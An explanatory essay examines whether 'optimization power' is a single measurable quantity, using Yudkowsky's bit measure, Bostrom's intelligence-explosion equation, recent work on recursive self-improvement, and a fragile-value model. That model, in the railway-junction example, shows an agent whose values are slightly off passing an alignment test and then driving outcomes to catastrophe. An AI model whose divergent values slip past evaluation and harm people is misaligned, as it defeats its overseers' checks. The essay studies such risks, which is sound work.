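# Is optimization power a single quantity that AI risk arguments can rely on?

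## What is optimization power, and how is it counted in bits?

In AI safety research, optimization power is how far a process pushes outcomes up a ranking from worse to better, compared with what would have happened without it. Writers in the field apply the term to AI systems, human engineers and natural selection. It matters because many arguments about dangerous AI have the form "the harder a system optimizes, the more dangerous it is", and "harder" suggests that optimization comes in amounts.

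A chess program steers the board toward positions in which it has won, and a better program does so more reliably. This informal idea of optimization power is easy to accept, but it is harder to say how much steering took place, and in what unit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, proposed a unit in two blog posts in 2008, and much of the later discussion either builds on his proposal or disputes it.

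### Small targets in large spaces

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them make a vehicle. Even among the arrangements that run, most would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. For example, almost any rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts would leave the car without a working air conditioner. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, but a car as good as the Corolla is still extremely unlikely to result from arranging atoms at random. Yudkowsky proposed using that improbability to measure the optimization power of whatever process produced the car.

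Putting a number on optimization power requires an *outcome space*, which is the set of everything that could have happened, described in as much detail as the problem needs. It also requires a *preference ordering*, a ranking of those outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed. Nobody has to hold these preferences. For example, a biologist can rank organisms by how well they replicate and treat natural selection as a process that moves populations up the ranking. But the ranking must be consistent. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A process that goes around this circle isn't optimizing anything on this account, because no direction counts as up.

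The calculation is then short. Take the outcome that came about. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, including that one. Divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the result:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose a player picks one card from a deck and wants it to be as high as possible, with aces high. Four of the 52 cards are at least as good as an ace, a share of 1/13, so picking an ace scores −log₂(1/13), or about 3.7 bits of optimization. Eight cards are at least as good as a king, a share of 2/13, so a king scores about 2.7 bits. A two scores zero because every card is at least as good as a two. Each halving of the share adds one bit, so ten bits is roughly a one-in-a-thousand result and twenty bits roughly one in a million. If the player wanted low cards instead, a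 two would score 3.7 bits and an ace zero.

Optimization power uses a logarithm because the raw shares quickly become unmanageably small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

### What would have happened anyway

Counting cards works because every card is equally likely to come up. Most outcomes are not like that, and so *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's fuller account, allows for weights. In place of a bare count it uses the probability that each outcome would have had if no optimizer had been at work. This is the *baseline distribution*: the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing. The formula becomes

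optimization power = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

and the number now has a plain reading. It is how surprised an observer would be to see things turn out this well, if the observer believed that nothing was pushing them in that direction.

Suppose a robot's job is to tidy a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy, and tidy is better. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. The robot goes in and the room ends up tidy. The baseline probability of an outcome at least this good is 1/2048, and 2048 is 2¹¹, so the robot's optimization power is 11 bits.

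Simply counting outcomes would give 1 bit, because only one of the two possible outcomes is at least as good as a tidy room. The difference between 1 and 11 bits comes entirely from the baseline. If the same robot worked in a house where somebody tidies the room every other day, the room would have been tidy anyway with probability 1/2, and the robot would score 1 bit for exactly the same movements. The number of bits therefore depends on the setting as well as the process, so anyone who quotes it has to name the baseline too. The baseline also has to give every outcome a nonzero probability. If a tidy room were impossible without the robot, the formula would give infinity.

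These 11 bits come from comparing the room as it is with the room as it would have been without the robot, so they remain even if an observer is quite sure that the robot works. The surer the observer is that the room would have stayed a mess, the higher the score. One natural way to score an unreliable robot is to average its results. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten gets 11 bits each time it succeeds and nothing when it fails, for an average of 9.9.

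People change baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky observes that when humans judge how impressive a solution is, they give almost no credit for solutions any human would find obvious, even ones a chimpanzee could never find, because their baseline already includes ordinary human competence. In his view, people in 2008 kept saying that AI had made no progress at all partly because they were comparing programs with an unintelligent human, and most of the programs did worse. The same programs would have scored well against a random-noise generator.

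The bit count also depends on the preference ranking, which can be invented after the fact to make any outcome look optimized. Thirty coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and under a ranking that puts exactly that string first, the result is a one-in-a-billion hit worth 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that attributing a goal to a mind is justified only if stating the goal and the mind's power shortens the overall description of what happens afterwards. Stating the goal invented for the coin flips takes as long as writing down the string, so it shortens nothing. For Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, the short statement that it plays to win lets an observer predict how the game will end without predicting any of its moves.

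### Rankings, utilities and KL divergence

A preference ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example, though Yudkowsky uses it to make a point about entropy. A switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If the two settings were equally likely beforehand, someone who forces the switch to the right one exerts 1 bit of optimization, compared with 11 for the robot that tidied the room. This is because the formula measures how unlikely a good outcome was, not how much was at stake.

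A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome so that the gaps between the numbers reflect how much better one outcome is than another. This matters when plans have uncertain results, because a ranking of outcomes may not settle which plan is better. Suppose a spotless room is better than a fairly tidy one, which is better than a mess. One plan is certain to leave the room fairly tidy, and another has an even chance of leaving it spotless or a mess. If the utilities are 0 for a mess, 6 for fairly tidy and 10 for spotless, the safe plan is better, with a utility of 6 against an average of 5 for the gamble. If the utility of fairly tidy is 4 instead, the gamble is better, even though the ranking of the three rooms is the same.

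Utility functions have no natural zero point or unit, much as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every utility, or multiplying every utility by 7, leaves every choice between plans unchanged. This makes it harder to base a measure of optimization on utilities, because a measure that changes when they are shifted or rescaled partly reflects the arbitrary choice of zero and unit.

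Yudkowsky suggests that, given a utility function, one can score plans as well as outcomes by finding what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by probability. The judge has to supply these probabilities. A mind that is better informed than the judge will pick plans that look mediocre to the judge but turn out well, so the judge will underrate it. A sign of this is that the mind's plans keep turning out better on average than the judge estimated.

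The other tool comes from statistics and knows nothing of better or worse. *KL divergence*, which takes its initials from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write Q(x) for the baseline probability of outcome x, and P(x) for its probability with the optimizer at work. Then

KL divergence of P from Q = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂ (P(x) ÷ Q(x))

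With base 2 the answer is in bits. With natural logarithms it is in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For a robot that always succeeds, P(tidy) is 1 and P(untidy) is 0. The tidy room contributes 1 × log₂(1 ÷ (1/2048)), which is 11 bits. The untidy room contributes nothing because its probability is 0, so the total is 11 bits, the same as before.

KL divergence and optimization power agree here because the robot puts all its probability on one outcome, and that outcome happens to be the best. They can also differ. If a room would have been tidy with probability 2047/2048 and a broken robot always wrecks it, the KL divergence is again 11 bits, because the robot raises the probability of a wrecked room from 1/2048 to 1. But for someone who likes tidy rooms, the robot's optimization power is zero, because both possible outcomes are at least as good as a wrecked room.

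### Power and intelligence

The bits measure what a process achieved, regardless of the resources it used. A program that tries every possible answer and keeps the best gets the same score as a program that goes straight to it. Yudkowsky accepted this and distinguished the two programs by their intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization, or optimization power divided by the time, computing and material used. He recalls a senior AI researcher who proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and objects that these should be counted among the resources used.

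If intelligence is efficient optimization, natural selection is powerful but unintelligent. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed a planet's worth of species and billions of years. A person who loses the use of their limbs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. *Measuring Optimization Power* adds breadth to the definition by requiring efficient optimization across domains, so a system that achieves a huge number of bits in a single board game does not qualify as intelligent.

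Yudkowsky held that optimization power is what matters in arguments about AI risk. If an AI system's actions wipe out humanity, it is no comfort that the system was "mechanical" or not really intelligent. A system with very little ability to steer the world toward outcomes it ranks higher can't do much harm or much good, whatever its mind is like.

He did not claim that anyone could calculate the number in practice. Outside small, formal problems, nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone give each a baseline probability. He compared optimization power to Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence. People can rarely apply that rule exactly, but it is still the standard for judging approximations.

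### The example of Shannon

Bits were an attractive unit for optimization power because they had already worked for information, which had seemed just as vague. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside most of what people ordinarily mean by information, including whether a message is true or meaningful, because this is irrelevant to the engineer who has to transmit it. He treated a message as one chosen from a set of possible messages, and took the logarithm of the size of the set as the natural measure of information. Adding one relay to a bank of relays doubles the number of states and raises the base-2 logarithm by one. On a logarithmic scale, two punched cards also hold twice as much as one, as we would expect. The statistician J. W. Tukey suggested the name "bit", for binary digit.

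Bits of optimization add across independent outcomes. If two rooms are independent and each has a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robots, the baseline probability that both are tidy is 1/2048 × 1/2048. Robots that leave both rooms tidy have therefore exerted 22 bits of optimization, 11 for each room.

Shannon also justified his formula by setting three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should change smoothly as the probabilities change. It should increase with the number of possibilities when they are equally likely. And it should be the same whether a choice is made in one step or two, so that a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has the same total as a coin flip followed, half the time, by a second choice between 2/3 and 1/3. He proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three requirements, which is minus the sum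 of each probability times its logarithm. He called this quantity entropy. He played the theorem down, though, and said the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications. They led to a theory of how far a message can be compressed and how fast a channel can carry it, which covered telegraphy, speech and television with the same unit.

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes optimization power as a kind of negative entropy relative to a preference ordering, and that ordering distinguishes it from Shannon's entropy. Any particular order of a well-shuffled deck of cards carries about 226 bits of information, but it represents no optimization to someone who doesn't care about the order. A theory of optimization therefore can't leave out purposes, as Shannon's theory left out those of the sender and receiver. Yudkowsky offered his formula as a simple mathematical idea of what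 more complicated methods are meant to do. He did not prove that it is the only formula satisfying a list of requirements, as Shannon did for entropy.

Later writers have proposed rival formulas, some based on utility functions and some on KL divergence, and critics have objected that improbability leaves out how difficult a result was to reach. A bit of information is the same thing in a telegraph cable and a television signal, but it is much less clear that a bit of optimization is the same thing in a chess program, a breeding population and a language model. Talk of optimizing harder may refer to one quantity or only to a family of loosely related ones.

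## Which AI risk arguments depend on an amount of optimization?

People could tell that one bath was hotter than another long before anyone built a thermometer. In the same way, an argument can speak of "more" optimization without relying on a measure as well behaved as metres or kilograms. Whether a formula for optimization power is good enough depends on the job it has to do, and there are four jobs that an argument might give it:

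- *Ranking one system on one goal.* A chess program that spends ten seconds on each move optimizes harder for winning than the same program with one second. The measure only has to put the two settings in the right order.
- *Comparing across systems and goals.* Someone may want to claim that the chess program optimizes harder than a robot that tidies rooms. One scale then has to cover different machines with different aims.
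- *Meaningful ratios.* "Twice as much optimization" has to mean something, which takes a true zero. A weight of 20 kilograms is twice a weight of 10, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is only the point at which water freezes.
- *Adding up parts.* The optimization that a research team does and the optimization that its AI assistants do have to combine into a total by some known rule, as the weights of two parcels do.

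Three common arguments about AI risk differ a great deal in how many of these they need.

### Strong search magnifies small errors

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends theoretical work on AI safety against the complaint that researchers who are short of time should run experiments instead. He points out that the number 82,000 contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved whether any number above 1 does the same in every base from 2 to 6, so a mathematician will call the question open. A scientist will reply that the odds against such a number are enormous, and that a check of every number up to 2,000 digits has found none. Garrabrant thinks anyone who just wants the right answer should listen to the scientist, because 99.99% is as good as 100% for most purposes. He argues that this changes when something is searching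 hard through the possibilities, and gives two examples with random numbers.

Suppose a computer draws a million numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each draw has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, the chance of landing more than 4 from zero in either direction.) If the computer keeps only the largest draw, that number exceeds 4 unless all million draws fall short, which has less than a one in a trillion chance of happening. With ten draws, the largest exceeds 4 only about 0.03% of the time. In Yudkowsky's units, keeping the largest of ten draws counts as a little over 3 bits of optimization, and keeping the largest of a million counts as about 20.

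A developer who runs a thousand random trials has a 97% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 0.003% of trials. But a search through a million options will almost always find the fault if it happens to score highly.

Garrabrant's other example concerns a small mistake in the target. This time the computer draws numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps whichever is furthest from 0.499. The best possible draw is 1, at a distance of 0.501, but 0 comes very close, at a distance of 0.499. If the reference point moves to 0.501, the order reverses and 0 narrowly beats 1. Someone who meant 0.499 and typed 0.501 has made an error of 0.002. Garrabrant compares ten draws with a million, and these percentages follow from his set-up:

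| Number of draws | Chance that the winner comes from the top end, aiming away from 0.499 | The same chance, aiming away from 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

With ten draws the typing error hardly matters. With a million, it produces the opposite result.

A reader replied in the comments that this is a fact about some problems and not about optimization in general. Strange cases matter if they happen to be the best solutions, or if an algorithm that ignores them can be exploited, and whether either is true depends on the details. The reply seems right, and a small change to Garrabrant's example supports it. Suppose the computer looks for the draw furthest from 0.3, and somebody types 0.302 by mistake. Under either setting, the computer picks a draw from the top end about 99.7% of the time with ten draws, and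 practically always with a million. The error is the same size as before, but it does no harm at any strength of search because 1 is now clearly the furthest point. The commenter added that when a claim is false in theory but true for every practical purpose, optimization will make use of its practical truth even if nobody has noticed it. For example, rocket engineers can ignore gravitational waves.

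Garrabrant's claim that any amount of optimization makes small errors seriously harmful is therefore too strong. But his argument shows that a test under weak search can be a poor guide to what strong search will do. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments that optimize against flawed rewards.

All of this requires only that we can rank amounts of search by one system for one goal. A million draws is a harder search than ten draws from the same source, which is clear without a theory of optimization. But a developer can't work out from a ranking alone how much search is too much. In the table, the trouble starts somewhere between ten and a thousand draws because the two ends differ in score by 0.002. With a different gap, it would start at a different point.

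Writers often make a broader version of the argument, which compares optimization power across systems and goals. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects that we would find a mess inside today's AI systems. He thinks a system asked to reach some target doesn't come close to caring about that target in a way that would turn out well "if we could scale up the system's optimization power" until it could achieve great technological feats. For this argument, a single measure would have to cover both a chatbot that answers questions and a machine that designs nanotechnology.

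Soares could drop the amount of optimization from his argument without losing much. He worries that an AI able to do its own science might one day be able to take over the world. Tests beforehand can't fully reproduce that situation, just as watching Bob pretend to be dictator of a small town won't show what he would do with a real army. The argument depends on which options the AI has, so a list of what it can do would serve as well as an amount of optimization.

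### Intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains optimization power as the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to improve through effort. The argument is that human researchers supply all the effort at first, until the system becomes capable enough to help improve itself. The smarter it gets, the more it helps, so progress speeds up unless further improvements become harder to find at a similar pace.

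Bostrom's optimization power is an input, unlike the quantity Yudkowsky counted in bits, which is a result. A laboratory could apply a great deal of optimization power in Bostrom's sense for a year and make no progress.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through the equation. Write I for the system's intelligence and suppose the total effort is αI + β, where αI is what the system contributes and β is what outsiders such as a research team contribute. If recalcitrance stays at a constant c, then

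dI/dt = (αI + β) ÷ c

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in a straight line with intelligence, the rate of growth settles toward a constant, so there is steady progress and no explosion. Benthall thinks recalcitrance could well rise, since a system may pick the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also observes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance.

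The equation requires all four. The sum αI + β adds a machine's effort to people's effort, so it needs a scale that covers both and a rule for combining them. The division implies that twice the effort brings twice the progress, so effort and progress need scales on which ratios are meaningful. Whether progress looks like an "explosion" also depends on the scale for intelligence. If a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, its progress appears to accelerate, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. We need a reason to prefer one scale before we can say which curve is right.

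Bostrom's defenders grant much of this. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of the book, says Bostrom needs intelligence to be a well-defined number only in a toy model. It points out that he calls the single dimension a simplifying assumption and describes his equations as "intended for illustration only". That is a fair defence, but it leaves Bostrom with a claim few people would dispute, that progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty. The open question is whether effort will grow faster, which illustrative equations can't show.

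The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar worry in 2008, in an online debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep them to itself, and take over the world once it is strong enough. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

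The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the failure partly to a lack of "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

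In a later post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson complained that people can invent new abstractions very easily. An idea like recursivity or optimization power should therefore be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone relies on it to forecast an unfamiliar one. Optimization power had no such record, though the rule is harsh, because few familiar cases resemble a truly new process. But it makes sense to ask which parts of the argument people can check against something that has already happened.

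By 2026, AI systems were helping with AI research, and economists had begun to estimate the feedback directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, do without optimization power and use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Their feedback loop has three links: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength. On their simplest calibration, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if

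(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they treat capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and get an elasticity of about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

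The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain would be only about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the figure is probably rising. Two of them, in a short note for METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, call the link from model capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain one and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

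The choice of unit for capability doesn't affect the result. Squaring the capability scale doubles the response of capability to algorithms from 6.5 to 13 and halves the response of research to capability, so their product stays the same. Capability only has to connect algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which people can measure in other ways. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Research effort is spending, adjusted for changes in the price of researchers and computing.

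Prices also provide a way to combine different research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth in human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, weighting each by its share of a laboratory's budget. This assumes that laboratories spend efficiently, and outsiders know very little about the shares. But these are ordinary problems of economic measurement, and better data could solve them.

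Whether capabilities are accelerating also depends on the choice of scale. If capability is the exponential of the Epoch index, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency always raises capability by about 6.5%. If capability is the index itself, the same gain raises it by about 0.04% at a score of 150, and by less at higher scores. The same models' capabilities could therefore be accelerating on one scale and slowing on the other, even if everyone agreed about the algorithms.

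A single number for capability can also hide which kind is growing. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into AI research, so that research could speed up without a matching change elsewhere. Improvements to different parts of training also don't simply add up. If training consists of two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, then stops falling until something improves the other stage.

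Some of the evidence in the paper is the kind Hanson wanted. From agriculture to semiconductors, steady technical progress has required more and more research effort. This undermines Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because each improvement may be harder than the last even for a machine that designs better machines. Whether AI research will break the historical pattern is an open question that depends on elasticities, not on the bits of optimization power Yudkowsky defined.

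### Fragile value

Some arguments are about where optimization ends up, not how fast it gets there. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that if a powerful system optimizes for a slightly altered description of what people want, the result may be worthless to them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical model in which optimizing power is a non-negative number k.

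In the model, people assign a value to every state the world could be in. Researchers train an agent until its own values pass some test of closeness to the human ones, and then release it to optimize. The model makes four assumptions about k:

- When k is zero, the agent changes nothing, and every outcome keeps its baseline probability.
- Raising k never lowers the average value of the outcome by the agent's own standards.
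- As k grows without limit, the agent becomes practically certain to reach outcomes close to the best it could have, again by its own standards.
- In the same limit, the average value of the outcome by the agent's standards approaches the highest possible.

When values have an upper and a lower bound, as they do in all of the paper's results, the last two assumptions are equivalent.

One example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent's ratings are identical except that it gives the crash 1.0. Cross and colleagues also describe a simple kind of optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome by e raised to the power of k times the agent's rating,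 and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If all four outcomes are equally likely to begin with, putting the two together gives:

| k | Chance of a crash | Average rating by the agent | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent does better by its own ratings all the way down the table, and the people do worse.

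Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if the average human rating falls to the lowest possible level as k grows without limit, whatever the baseline and the kind of optimizer. They ask how strict the test has to be to keep out every catastrophic agent. If the world has finitely many outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, the test has to reject any agent that rates even one outcome wrongly. If people consider some outcomes perfect, a catastrophic agent has to misjudge all of those and at least one more, which makes it easier to catch.

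In a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic set of values will pass any such test, even one that requires very close agreement over almost all of the world. The proof constructs these values by adding a very thin spike to the human values at the worst possible state, so that the agent rates that state highest. The spike is too narrow for the test to detect, but strong optimization will find it.

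Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong if it trades those things off differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the trade-off it has learned, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

All four results need only a ranking of k, because their assumptions involve only the order of its values, the starting point at zero and what happens in the limit. They would still hold if every k were replaced with its square. The same k can also mean different things for different optimizers. The definition allows an optimizer that jumps straight to its favourite outcome as soon as k is above zero. At k = 0.01, that optimizer crashes the trains every time, while the Boltzmann optimizer crashes them about 25% of the time, hardly more often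 than if it did nothing. The theorems cover both because they depend only on the limit.

For the same reason, the theorems don't establish when the danger begins. In the railway table, most of the harm comes after k = 1, but that figure depends on the type of optimizer and the scale of the ratings. If the agent rated outcomes out of 10 instead of out of 1, the Boltzmann optimizer would reach a 70% chance of a crash at k = 1. The choice of unit for a utility function is arbitrary, yet here it changes this measure of power tenfold.

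The existence of a catastrophic agent that passes the test also doesn't show that training will probably produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that most natural values that pass a strict test would be well aligned with human ones, and they describe the spike in their proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk requires knowing which values training tends to produce, which their model does not include. The risk also depends on how far up the scale of k any real system will get. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, which require more than a ranking because the designer has to pick a level at which to stop.

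## Do the formal measures give the same answer?

The arguments about strong search and fragile value need only a measure that ranks different efforts toward one goal. The proposed measures can disagree even about that ranking, and an example with three possible outcomes is enough to show it.

Suppose the outcomes are worst, middle and best, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a probability of 1/3 if nobody intervenes. Action A always produces the middle outcome. Action B produces the worst outcome half the time and the best outcome the other half. The expected utility is 3 for A, 2 for B, and about 2.33 for doing nothing. Anyone with these utilities should therefore prefer A to doing nothing, and doing nothing to B.

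Yudkowsky's formula gives the reverse order. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle one −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58, and the best −log₂(1/3), or about 1.58. A always scores 0.58, while B averages half of 1.58, or 0.79. Doing nothing averages 0.72, because good outcomes sometimes happen anyway. A therefore scores lowest, even though it is the only action that improves the outcome on average.

The two actions come from *Optimisation Measures* by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), who wanted to know whether optimization could have a mathematical theory like Shannon's theory of information. They wrote down the properties a good measure should have, then looked for formulas that have them.

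### Six requirements and a seventh

Their measure takes in the baseline distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function, and returns a number. They wanted it to have six formal properties:

- *Continuity.* Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
- *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
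- *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- *Strict monotonicity.* If one action has a higher expected utility than another, it gets a higher score.
- *Convex-linearity.* If a coin flip decides between two actions, the arrangement as a whole scores the average of the two. The same goes for weighted coins.

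The two invariance requirements are needed because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Convex-linearity comes from information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information in its possible messages.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which they considered the most important on their list but didn't try to make precise. A measure is weird if, for example, an outcome that can't happen greatly changes its value. It is interesting if it might lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility functions directly. Among quantities built from probabilities, information is interesting in this sense, but the odds ratio isn't, because it only restates a probability in another form.

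Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible outcomes, meets three of the six. It uses only the order of the utilities, so rescaling or shifting them makes no difference, and an average is convex-linear by construction. It isn't strictly monotonic, as actions A and B show, and it doesn't start from zero, since doing nothing scores 0.72 bits. It isn't continuous either. As the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 toward 4, the best outcome still scores 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, when its score drops to 0.58.

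Some of this results from the averaging, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the bits for an outcome that has already happened. Yudkowsky's separate method for scoring uncertain plans ranks them by expected utility, so it could never put B above A.

### Why the six lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove in their Proposition 1 that any measure with all six properties is expected utility with a particular zero and unit.

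Any action amounts to a probability distribution over outcomes. By convex-linearity, its score is the average of those outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. So for a given baseline and goal, the scores of the individual outcomes determine the whole measure.

Strict monotonicity connects that list to the utilities. The middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3, and so does a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. Their scores must also be equal. If the gamble scored higher, we could slightly lower its chance of the best outcome. Its expected utility would then be below 3, but its score would still be higher, which would violate strict monotonicity. If the gamble scored lower, slightly raising its chance of the best outcome would lead to a similar contradiction. The score of the middle outcome therefore lies three quarters of the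 way from the worst outcome's score to the best outcome's, just as 3 lies three quarters of the way from 0 to 4.

The same reasoning fixes every other outcome in a larger problem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, established the general result: two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same way can differ only in their zero and their unit. The list of scores is such a function. Doing nothing has to score zero, which settles the zero, and we are left with

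score = (expected utility with the action − expected utility at the baseline) ÷ unit

The unit may depend on the baseline and the goal but not on the action. Because of the invariance requirements, it must also scale with the utilities, so that multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the result.

The six requirements contradict one another unless we exclude people who are indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose we multiply the utilities 0, 3 and 4 by 1/10, then 1/100, and so on. Scaling invariance keeps A's positive score the same at every step, so continuity implies that A still has that score when all the utilities are 0. But expected utility hasn't changed then, so the score should be zero. Excluding complete indifference removes the contradiction, and this seems a minor restriction, since an indifferent person has no goal to optimize.

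The remaining measure is expected utility on a new scale, so it almost certainly fails the requirement to be interesting. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that we could still learn something from some subtle choice of unit, but they call their result moderately strong evidence against that possibility.

### Choosing a unit

The formula is more useful for risk arguments than its authors' disappointment suggests. A raises expected utility by 2/3 and B lowers it by 1/3, so A's gain is twice the size of B's loss, whatever unit utility is measured in. If the goal and baseline stay the same, the six requirements give both a ranking and meaningful ratios.

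These measures don't let us compare scores across goals, because nothing connects the unit for one goal to the unit for another. We could divide each score by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which is 4 in the example and gives A a score of 0.167. Or we could divide by the standard deviation of utility at the baseline, which measures how widely the utilities spread around their average. That is about 1.70 and gives A a score of 0.39.

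Now suppose someone else cares only about whether the best outcome happens, and finds an action that raises its probability from 33% to 51%. This scores 0.177 if the unit is the gap between best and worst, which is higher than A's score, but 0.37 if the unit is the standard deviation, which is lower than A's. Both units satisfy the six requirements here, so the requirements don't determine which of the two optimized harder.

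In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimization, tried to find a natural unit for optimization power. He treated expected utility as changing continuously over time and wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant positive amount of optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, because he thought it natural for optimizing processes to improve themselves and get increasing returns.

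The rate at which expected utility changes has the right sign but doesn't give exponential growth. Dividing that rate by expected utility gives exponential growth but has the wrong sign when expected utility is negative, because a fall divided by a negative number is positive. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value of expected utility, but said this felt "totally ad hoc".

For a single action, the equivalent is the change in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the baseline expected utility. That gives A 0.67 ÷ 2.33, or 0.29, and B −0.14. But the score changes if we add a constant to every utility. Adding 100 lowers A's score to 0.0065, and subtracting 7/3 makes the formula divide by zero. Altair defended the measure by suggesting that utility might have a natural zero. A process with no resources can't do anything, so having no resources could count as zero utility.

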